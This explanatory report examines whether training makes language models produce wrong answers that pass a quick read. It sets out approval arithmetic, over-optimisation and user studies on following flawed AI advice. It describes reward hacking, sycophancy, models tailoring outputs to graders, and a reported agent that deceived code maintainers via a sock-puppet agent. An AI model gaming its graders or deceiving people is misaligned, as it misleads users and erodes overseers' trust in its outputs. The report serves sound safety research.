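# Whether language models optimise for outputs that look convincing on a quick read

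## What the question asks

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them first to predict text, and then to produce answers that score well when judged by paid annotators, users pressing a thumbs-up button, automatic tests or other language models. Much of this judging is quick, so the question is whether the models have learned to write answers that look right to a hurried reader rather than answers that are right.

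An invented example shows the kind of answer in question. A manager asks a chatbot for the average yearly growth of a firm whose revenue rose by 50% in one year and fell by 40% in the next. The reply has a small table with both figures, a line of arithmetic (50 minus 40 is 10, divided by two years) and a conclusion in bold type that revenue grew by 5% a year on average. The manager reads it for thirty seconds and finds nothing wrong, because the figures match the request, the subtraction is right and the tone is confident. To catch the mistake, the manager has to work out the revenue separately. Revenue of 100 would rise to 150 and then fall by 40% to 90, an average decline of about 5% a year.

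A single answer like this proves little, since people make the same mistake with percentages. The question is whether training makes such answers more common or harder to catch, and that depends on how developers build a chatbot.

### From text prediction to a chatbot

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but is poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. In its raw form, it completed a sentence about the American president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a version with further training, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

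Some of that further training is imitation. Developers show the model example questions with good answers, which teaches it the form of a reply. About 10,000 examples were enough in the method OpenAI published with InstructGPT in 2022.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. It exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, while most people can say which of two answers they like better. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any answer a single number, higher for answers that people would probably prefer. The chatbot then writes answers to tens of thousands of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In symbols, if r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, training seeks the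 model with the highest value of

average r(x, y) − β · D

where D measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and β sets how heavily drift counts. Without some such penalty the optimiser tends to chase the score into repeated text or nonsense.

The score does not show why an annotator preferred an answer. The annotator may have picked it for its accuracy, its tidy headings or its friendly opening, but the reward model is trained only on the choices.

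For mathematics and programming, developers can often drop the reward model. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the same procedure with a check in place of r. The check may give 1 if the answer matches a known solution and 0 otherwise, or it may run unit tests, which are small programs that try out code on chosen inputs. A small set of tests can miss errors, as a quick reader can, because code that fails only on untested inputs still gets the full reward.

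In other cases, language models do much of the judging. Lambert says that in 2026 a comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. The judging model often works from a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. Its ten criteria include the number of artefacts, the spread of cultures, the sense of intrigue and the consistency of the format. Only one criterion mentions accuracy, along with good organisation, and none requires checking that the artefacts exist.

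Current chatbots go through many rounds of training that mix these methods. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 finished with a round that combined checkable problems with preference-based reward models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company tries to capture in its reward signals. In this report, "grader" means any person or program that does the scoring at any of these points.

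### Correctness, approval and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three measures in its experiment, and the same division is useful here. Correctness is whether an answer is right by a standard set without time pressure, such as a full suite of tests or a panel of experts with no time limit. Approval is whether a human judge, usually one person with limited time, accepts the answer. The training reward is the automatic score that stands in for approval, because asking a person about every answer would cost far too much.

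The reward is a proxy for approval, which is itself a proxy for correctness, and either proxy can fail. A model may stumble on a quirk in the reward model, such as the repeated rare tokens Lambert mentions, which happen to raise the score. That is a nuisance, but anyone who looks at the output will reject it. The manager's growth figure illustrates the second failure, because the person reading it would approve of it too.

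If readers approve of more answers after training but correctness stays the same, this suggests that the model is optimising for outputs that look convincing. It can also mean that the model explains its right answers better. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right both before and after training. Before training, readers accept 60 answers, of which 40 are right and 20 are wrong. After training, they accept 68. If the extra eight are right answers that readers used to reject, training has improved the explanations and done no harm. If the extra eight are wrong, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that readers accept as correct, has risen from 40% (20 of 50) to 56% (28 of 50). Approval and correctness are the same in both cases, so those two numbers alone are not enough to distinguish them.

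The false positive rate can also mislead, because it can rise when a model has only improved. If the model stops making obvious mistakes, only the subtle ones are left, and readers miss a larger share of those. Comparing the two versions on questions that both got wrong at least partly guards against this.

Polish means features that make an answer look better without making it more correct, such as length, formatting, fluency and a confident tone. Polish alone proves nothing, because clear, well-organised writing also helps people find the step that matters, including the step that is wrong. Lambert regards style as crucial to how people take information in. If the chatbot had used the same neat table to set out the firm's revenue year by year, the manager would have seen the 90 at once.

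### Error, hallucination and sycophancy

Models also give wrong answers for reasons that have little to do with how readers will react. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The correct answer is 1. This is plain error (some taxonomies class it as hallucination, because the answer contradicts the prompt). Readers have no reason to prefer "2" to "1", and they can check the answer in a couple of seconds. Plain errors should occur where the task is hard for the model. If errors are instead concentrated where readers are unlikely to check, something other than the difficulty of the task is contributing to them.

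A hallucination is a confident, plausible falsehood. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?", and each invented an answer: "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". These answers would pass a quick read, but a model can produce such falsehoods before anyone has judged its answers. Text prediction teaches a model what a birthday or a fund looks like. If a particular fact follows no pattern and appears only once in the training text, the model can learn little beyond what facts of that type look like. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model trained only on text prediction should get roughly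 20% or more of birthdays wrong. A plausible falsehood is therefore weak evidence about what later training rewarded, unless such falsehoods become more frequent or more convincing during that training.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, give the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and a model that calls the user brilliant and agrees. They count such agreement as sycophancy only if the model gets the sum right when the question comes without the user's opinion, because otherwise the agreement might be due to ignorance. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a similar definition. The user must express a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model must shift towards it, and the shift must compromise independent judgement or needed correction. Warmth, politeness and agreeing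 with someone who is right do not count.

Sycophancy is closely related to the behaviour in question, more so than any other, because the same approval can reinforce both. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, whose training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the update, and the company launched it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model was validating doubts and fuelling anger, and its early assessment was that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. Sycophancy differs, however, in that it needs a user with a view to flatter, and a sycophantic answer may go on pleasing that user however long they spend over it. The growth figure doesn't flatter anyone, and it stops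 being convincing once the manager checks it with a calculator.

### Three meanings of "optimise"

If training does make wrong answers more convincing, describing this as optimising for a quick read could mean any of three things, which involve quite different assumptions about the model.

The most modest interpretation is that training has selected habits that happen to please quick readers. The model need not represent a reader at all. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. A chatbot could learn to write bold conclusions and reassuring arithmetic in the same way. Evidence for this would be that readers accept more of a model's wrong answers after training than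 before, and ideally that the effect shrinks in a second training run with stricter graders. If habit is the full explanation, the answers should also stay much the same whoever the model expects to read them. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, suspects that learned heuristics of roughly this kind drive most of what he calls apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to appear to have done well.

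A stronger claim is that the model adapts its answer to the reader or grader it expects. Højmark and colleagues use the term reward-seeking for the general case, in which a model conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. To test this, the experimenter has to change the model's belief while keeping the task fixed, and see whether its behaviour changes. Comparing the model before and after training is not enough. For example, the experimenter could tell the chatbot either that an accountant will recalculate every figure or that a manager will skim the reply on a phone. Some difference between the two replies would be reasonable, since a manager who is skimming wants a shorter text. The claim holds only if the shorter text is wrong more often or leaves out doubts that the accountant's reply includes.

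Simply telling the model may not work, because models can be suspicious of claims in their prompts. Changing only its belief about graders isn't enough either, because a model that learns that graders reward a certain style may infer that users want it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a feature and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers its opposite. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. If the copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference influenced the model more. They treat a model's written reasoning about its grader as suggestive but a poor measure, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without stating it, and what it writes often doesn't match what it then does.

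The remedy depends on whether the behaviour is a bad habit or the model is fitting its outputs to what its grader rewards. Better grading should gradually remove a habit. In the second case, stricter training may only teach the model what the stricter grader rewards, and leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged.

The strongest claim is that the model gives the convincing answer even though it has the means to tell that the answer is wrong. Testing this requires knowing what the model believes as well as what it states. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, provided that the answer stays consistent across related questions. A second prompt pressures the model to state something else. The benchmark measures accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the statement with the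 belief. For the growth figure, one could ask the model in a fresh conversation what remains of 100 after a rise of 50% and a fall of 40%. A model that answers 90 every time but still gives the manager a figure of 5% growth has contradicted its belief. Even then, the word "average" may have prompted the wrong method, as it does in people. The evidence would be much stronger if, with the task worded the same way, the model made the mistake when it expected the reader to skim but not when it expected a careful reader.

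Measurements inside the model may also help. Vennemeyer and colleagues recorded the internal activations of several models on short exchanges in which the user's claim was sometimes true and sometimes false. They averaged the activations for agreement with a false claim, subtracted the average for everything else, and used the difference as a measure of such agreement. On simple arithmetic, by the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, measures of this kind separated agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones almost perfectly, although in both cases the model's output just repeats the user's claim. Adding the difference back into the activations made the model endorse false claims more often but barely changed how often it endorsed true ones. So a model can carry a signal that a claim is false while repeating it. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open whether such a signal amounts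 to deception.

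## Why training could reward appearance over correctness

The theoretical case for expecting convincing wrong answers has four premises, none of which requires a model that wants to fool anyone:

1. The people and programs that judge answers accept some wrong ones.
2. Training makes accepted answers more likely, whether or not they are right.
3. A model can learn habits that get more of its wrong answers accepted.
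4. Learning those habits is sometimes easier than learning to be right.

In two versions of an experiment by Wen and colleagues, people had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, and they accepted 41% and 47% of the wrong answers, even though the model had had no RLHF. A reward model learns only from judges' choices, so training favours the answers that judges accept. Most of the disagreement is about whether models learn to produce convincing answers more easily than correct ones.

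### A simple model of approval

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p. A judge accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b, so b is the false positive rate. The share of all answers that the judge accepts is

approval = pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), and a hurried judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The judge then approves 70% of all answers (0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70). The table compares two ways of raising that rate, for this judge and for a careful one who accepts only 10% of wrong answers.

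| Judge | Approval at the start | Wrong answers become more convincing | Accuracy rises to p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried (b = 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.78 (b rises to 0.6) | 0.75 |
| Careful (b = 0.1) | 0.58 | 0.60 (b rises to 0.15) | 0.66 |

Training that rewards only approval gains more under the hurried judge from making wrong answers convincing than from improving accuracy. With the careful judge, polish raises approval by 0.02, while the same gain in accuracy raises it by 0.08.

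The sizes of these steps are assumptions, however, and the result depends on them. To separate the incentive from the step size, consider a small change in each quantity. When p rises, some answers that the judge would have accepted at rate b become answers that the judge accepts at rate a, so each of them gains a − b. When b rises, only the wrong answers benefit, and they make up 1 − p of the total. Therefore:

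slope for accuracy = a − b

slope for convincingness = 1 − p

With the hurried judge, the reward rises by 0.5 per unit of p (accuracy) and by 0.4 per unit of b (the share of wrong answers accepted). An equal increase in accuracy therefore still raises the reward more, even though this judge accepts 40% of wrong answers. Convincingness came out ahead in the table because b rose by 0.2 while p rose by only 0.1. If polish had raised the careful judge's b by 0.2, it would have added 0.08, the same as the gain in accuracy. With a careful judge, accuracy raises the reward more (a slope of 0.8 instead of 0.5), and polish presumably has less influence. The arithmetic shows only the first effect, and the second is a claim about people that has to be tested in experiments.

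On a hard task that the model gets right only 20% of the time, the slope for convincingness is 0.8, while the hurried judge's slope for accuracy is still 0.5. In general, a point of convincingness adds more reward than a point of accuracy when p is below 1 − (a − b). This threshold is 0.5 for the hurried judge and 0.2 for the careful one. Accuracy is also likely to be harder to improve on hard tasks, so the available gains in p will tend to be small.

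The two slopes also affect each other. Once b reaches 0.6, the slope for accuracy is down to 0.3. If b reached 0.9, being right would add no reward, because the judge would accept right and wrong answers equally often. A model that first becomes more convincing therefore has less to gain from becoming more accurate. A model that first becomes more accurate also has less to gain from becoming more convincing, because it gives fewer wrong answers that the judge could be persuaded to accept.

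Annotators more often compare two answers than accept or reject one, but hard tasks cause problems for comparisons too. If both answers are wrong, annotators can't choose between them on correctness unless one is less wrong than the other. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, both are wrong in (1 − p)² of comparisons, which is 16% when p is 0.6 and 64% when p is 0.2. On a hard task, the reward model may therefore learn mostly about qualities other than correctness from these comparisons.

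### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Wen and colleagues apply it to human approval, which they expect to become less accurate as an evaluation when training optimises for it.

Part of the reason is that selecting answers by score favours those whose scores are too high. Suppose that an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with the same spread. The top-scoring answer out of ten will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical answer, and its score will overstate its quality by the same amount. For the top answer out of a thousand, both figures are about 2.3. Choosing from more answers therefore still improves quality in this case, but the overstatement grows just as fast. If large errors are much more common than large differences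 in quality, the highest scores will mostly reflect errors, and the quality of the selected answers can fall back towards the average.

Reward models are especially vulnerable to this. They learn from comparisons between answers written by existing models, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers unlike those, where the scores are less reliable. Researchers call the result over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. The drift penalty in RLHF (the β · D term) limits over-optimisation, but it probably does less to prevent a mistake like the 5% growth figure, which looks like ordinary business prose and needs very little drift.

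Early examples of models exploiting their reward were crude. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The boat went in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of racing, because hitting them earned reward. In 2017 researchers rewarded a model for high scores on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, and the model produced barely readable summaries. In 2023 a model trained on a reward model of Stack Exchange upvotes produced longer answers of lower quality. Wen and colleagues list all three as cases in which the model exploited its reward without misleading people. These cases are evidence that training follows the score, but not that it produces answers that fool a reader.

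The boat example also shows that the argument assumes little about what goes on inside a model. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) uses it to distinguish reward hacking, getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend, from reward-seeking. The boat was reward hacking but had no concept of reward. The approval model likewise predicts what training will reinforce, but not whether the trained model ever considers its grader.

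Fooling people is harder than fooling a reward model, because a trick learned from the reward model's scores must also work on people. Wen and colleagues suggest that it might, because the reward model learned from people's choices and can pick up their weaknesses. If rhetorical arguments sway annotators, the reward model will tend to score such arguments highly, and a chatbot that learns to produce them will sway other readers too.

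Developers can add monitors, programs that look for cheating during training and take reward away when they find it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that recent leading models still reward hack, and that these penalties can reinforce the cheating that the monitor misses. A monitor that is useful early in training may miss cheating later. In the approval model, the monitor starts with a low b and training raises it.

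### Judges who see only part of what happened

Some judges miss a problem because they cannot see it. In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. The people judging it had one camera angle, so they could not tell whether the hand was holding the ball or was only between the ball and the camera. In 2024, Lang and colleagues proved a theorem about such cases, assuming that RLHF otherwise works perfectly.

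Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s. The judge sees only part of s, so they estimate its value by averaging over the sequences that could have produced what they saw, weighted by how likely each one is. Call this estimate G_obs(s). Given unlimited comparisons, a reward model trained as if the judge saw all of s will learn G_obs instead of G, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. Training then favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, which is the behaviour that best persuades the judge that good things happened.

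The judge can err in either direction. Let overestimation be the average amount by which the judge rates events too highly, counting zero where there is no such error, and let underestimation be the same for ratings that are too low. Then, for any behaviour,

average judged value − average true value = overestimation − underestimation

If the behaviour the judge rates highest is not the truly best one, moving from the best to the highest-rated raises the judged value and lowers the true value. The gap between the two values grows, which means that overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both. Lang and colleagues have a term for each case, and neither term implies intent. Deceptive inflation is a rise in overestimation that goes with a higher judged value. Overjustification is a fall in underestimation that reduces true value, because too much effort goes into making good work visible.

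In an invented example, a software agent tries to install a program and succeeds 60% of the time. Success is worth 1, a failure with a visible error message is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error message is worth −0.5, because somebody will lose time over it later. A judge who sees no error message assumes an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the result at 0.7.

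- An agent that leaves error messages visible has a true value of 0.6 and a judged value of 0.42.
- An agent that hides them has a true value of 0.4 and a judged value of 0.7. This is deceptive inflation.
- An agent that leaves them visible, and follows each success with a long report that removes all doubt but wastes 0.1 of the value, has a true value of 0.54 and a judged value of 0.54. This is overjustification.

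The judge prefers both of the worse agents to the best one. Experience would only partly correct this. If the judge learned that the second agent's silence hides failures 40% of the time, they would cut its rating from 0.7 to 0.4. But as long as they treated every silence the same way, hiding the message would still score better than showing it.

The approval model is a special case in which answers are either right or wrong and the judge either accepts or rejects them. Overestimation is then (1 − p)b, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and underestimation is p(1 − a), the share that are right but rejected.

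The theorem applies less clearly to quick reading, because it concerns judges who lack information and whom more time would not help. A hurried reader fits if the unread or unchecked part of an answer counts as hidden, and if the reader makes sensible allowance for what might be there. Many readers who skim may make no such allowance, and the problem could then be worse than the theorem implies. The theorem also compares the best possible behaviours under unlimited data, so it gives the direction of the error but not its size, or how far real training goes in that direction.

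### Guessing, as in an exam

Kalai and colleagues describe a pressure towards confident answers that would exist even if the grader caught every mistake. If an exam has no penalty for mistakes, a student who is unsure of an answer should guess, because a blank is certain to score nothing. Many tests of language models work in the same way. If a correct answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with probability c of being right scores c on average, so guessing beats admitting ignorance whenever c is above zero. The same scoring favours precise bluffs. A model that doesn't know a date does better to name a particular day than a season, because only the exact date can score.

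Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers on a ten-point scale, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A guess then earns

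c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 80% sure does better to say that it doesn't know. Some human exams have had penalties for the same reason, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

This incentive doesn't depend on quick reading, but quick reading makes it stronger. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, the careful judge from the approval model would accept it 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), and the hurried judge would accept it 45% of the time. The hurried judge would have to accept an honest "I don't know" almost half the time for it to compete with the guess.

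Kalai and colleagues' argument is weakest where it links benchmarks to training. A benchmark measures a finished model, so it can encourage guessing only if developers train with similar scoring or use benchmark results to choose between versions of a model. Both are plausible, given how much attention leaderboards get, but the paper argues for the link from incentives and doesn't measure it. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that RLHF and related methods have reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

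### Reasons to expect correctness anyway

The easiest way to look right is often to be right. A true answer about a familiar subject already fits everything the reader knows or might look up, while a false one has to be made to fit. In the approval model, training rewards accuracy whenever a is greater than b, meaning whenever the judge has any skill at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that can already answer correctly usually gains nothing by answering differently, though flattery is an exception. The danger is mainly in questions that the model would get wrong anyway, or that take a lot of unseen work to get right.

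Automatic checks are also unaffected by presentation. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so its b is practically zero and polish can't raise it. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove. A wrong program can pass unit tests if there are few of them. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it, whereas the benchmark that supplied the problems has an average of 34 per problem. A program that handles simple inputs but fails on large numbers would get past most of these people.

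Good tests can even restrain a model that is thinking about its reward. In one of Meinke's examples, a model sees that it could pass unit tests by writing the expected results into its code, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the task properly. The developers get the outcome they wanted, but this depends on the model continuing to expect that a grader will check its code.

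Developers also remove failures that they notice, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Kalai and colleagues think a single extra test could fix the habit of opening replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word hardly affects a model's other scores. Guessing is harder to remove, since a model that stops guessing loses points on most benchmarks. Removing noticed failures is a good reason to doubt that crude tricks will last, but it protects much less against errors that the developers' own reviewers would also miss on a quick read.

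### Christiano's warning

Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF when he led alignment research at OpenAI, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton regard RLHF as a temporary fix. They object that training gives models an incentive to get a high score and doesn't teach them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading as they become more capable.

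That much is close to the argument from approval, but Christiano goes further. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. This claim is about reward-seeking, and no argument about incentives can establish it.

One of his examples came from an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. In Field's account, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When it encountered human maintainers, it created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and helped persuade them that the request was reasonable. It is unknown whether hurried human ratings contributed to this deception, since training on automatically checked tasks could also reward finishing a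 task by any means.

Christiano opened the lectures by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at about even if development continues as fast as possible. Graders who reward appearances are far from enough to support such a forecast. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also bases it on a possible rapid jump to systems far more capable than people, and on companies being unable to slow down safely. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help over the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

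## What readers catch and miss in AI answers

In the approval model, a judge accepts a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones. Researchers can estimate both by showing people AI answers already known to be correct or wrong. They can also present the same wrong answer in different ways. If people accept it more often when it is longer or friendlier, presentation can raise b.

These experiments test readers, so they don't show how models came to write as they do. In some, the experimenters chose the errors themselves, for instance by secretly instructing a chatbot to give a wrong answer. People can also fall for fluent errors that no training process selected. To find out whether training shaped the errors, researchers have to compare answers from the same model before and after training.

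### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people in a university laboratory seven puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10.

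In the experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. The participants did not know this (summarised in Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

People with access to a chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Including the puzzles on which they never opened it, they solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. They were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, against 65% for people working alone), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

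These figures give a = 0.93 and b = 0.80 in the approval model. With a judge like that, a one-point gain in convincingness adds more reward than a one-point gain in accuracy whenever the language model is right less than 87% of the time.

The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have given the tempting answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. People consulted the chatbot on only about half of these puzzles, so the fall was probably closer to twice as large when they did.

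In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people the option of not answering. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time. The researchers had picked details that hardly appear in online text, so the errors were probably ordinary hallucinations of the kind that Kalai and colleagues trace to text prediction.

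In the first experiment (314 people), participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with 310 people and pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The last three experiments also scored correctness. Among people with no money at stake, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with AI got 9.2%. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers that people would have given on their own.

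Confidence moved in the opposite direction. In the third experiment (812 people), it averaged 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it when no money was at stake. Even when the advice appeared without people asking for it, in the fifth experiment (853 people), the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

These answers had little polish because the researchers had told the model to answer briefly. A short, specific answer was apparently enough to convince readers. This makes the incentive to guess look stronger, since a model's guesses will often reach people who would otherwise have had no answer.

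Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such unreliable advice cannot be sensible delegation to a good tool. That seems too strong. The participants couldn't easily have known that the questions were a trap for the model, and people who usually get good answers from a chatbot have some reason to trust it on film trivia. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on five of the six questions. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. Almost all the advice was wrong, so the experiments also give no value for a and don't show how well people tell good advice from bad.

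### Fluency, friendliness and length

In research at Radboud University in the Netherlands, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

Fluency therefore made up for the loss of correctness, at least in people's ratings, which is the risk described in the approval model. However, a high rating doesn't prove that the reader missed the chatbot's mistakes, because someone may notice a wrong date and still prefer the chatbot that writes well.

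People seem to forgive a chatbot's hallucinations more readily when it comes across as human. Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Can you imagine?*, ran an online experiment on customer service chatbots. The more human a chatbot seemed, the more satisfied people were with the service, and the less a hallucination reduced their satisfaction.

A thumbs-up has the same effect on training whether the reader missed a mistake in the answer or noticed it and forgave it. The difference matters for the reader, because someone who has noticed the mistake won't act on it. It also affects the remedy, since more time may help people who miss errors but gives those who forgive them no new reason to mark the answer down.

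The results on friendliness come closer to measuring belief. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

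People who received the highly conversational version were more likely to find the information credible. Liao and Sundar argue that this is because conversation weakens a "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that a reply written for a person's own question seems tailored to them.

A claim can gain credibility and still seem false to most people, so this result doesn't mean that most participants would have chosen ginger over chemotherapy. The experiment also used only false answers. If a conversational style makes true claims more credible by the same amount, it leaves people no worse at telling true from false. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured agreement instead of credibility, and found that a warmer chatbot made people agree more often with its incorrect answers.

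Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured whether people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each of them 40 questions with a model's answers. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions, at school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

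The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often a person was more confident in the right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities for the same answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful that readers did not get from the explanations.

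That gap bears on whether a model can detect that an answer is wrong, but it is weak evidence about training. The explanations came from finished chatbots, and Steyvers and colleagues did not compare them with explanations from the same models before RLHF. A model that had only learned to imitate confident textbook prose could leave out the same uncertainty.

In a second round, with 179 of the 301 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", about nine words. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations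 and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference.

Length thus seems to make right and wrong answers more acceptable alike, and this changes the arithmetic of the approval model. The earlier calculation assumed that a model becomes more convincing only on its wrong answers, which gave a slope of 1 − p. If a longer explanation raises both a and b by 0.05, approval rises by 0.05 whatever the model's accuracy:

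p(a + 0.05) + (1 − p)(b + 0.05) = pa + (1 − p)b + 0.05

The slope for this general kind of polish is 1, and the slope for accuracy (a − b) can never exceed 1. A model can therefore gain by writing at length on every question, without identifying which answers are wrong. The gain stops once readers accept nearly everything.

The participants could hardly have checked the answers, though. Most lacked expertise in the multiple-choice subjects, and the researchers told the trivia groups not to look anything up. In the multiple-choice experiments, people could give their own answer instead, but they kept the model's 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Accepting the model's answer was often their best available choice, and more time would probably not have helped much.

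### What extra time changes

None of the experiments on style compared hurried readers with unhurried ones, and neither did Marcoccia and colleagues. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators a time limit but had no untimed group. Participants in these studies may well have read quickly, but the studies can't separate the effect of haste from that of ignorance or trust.

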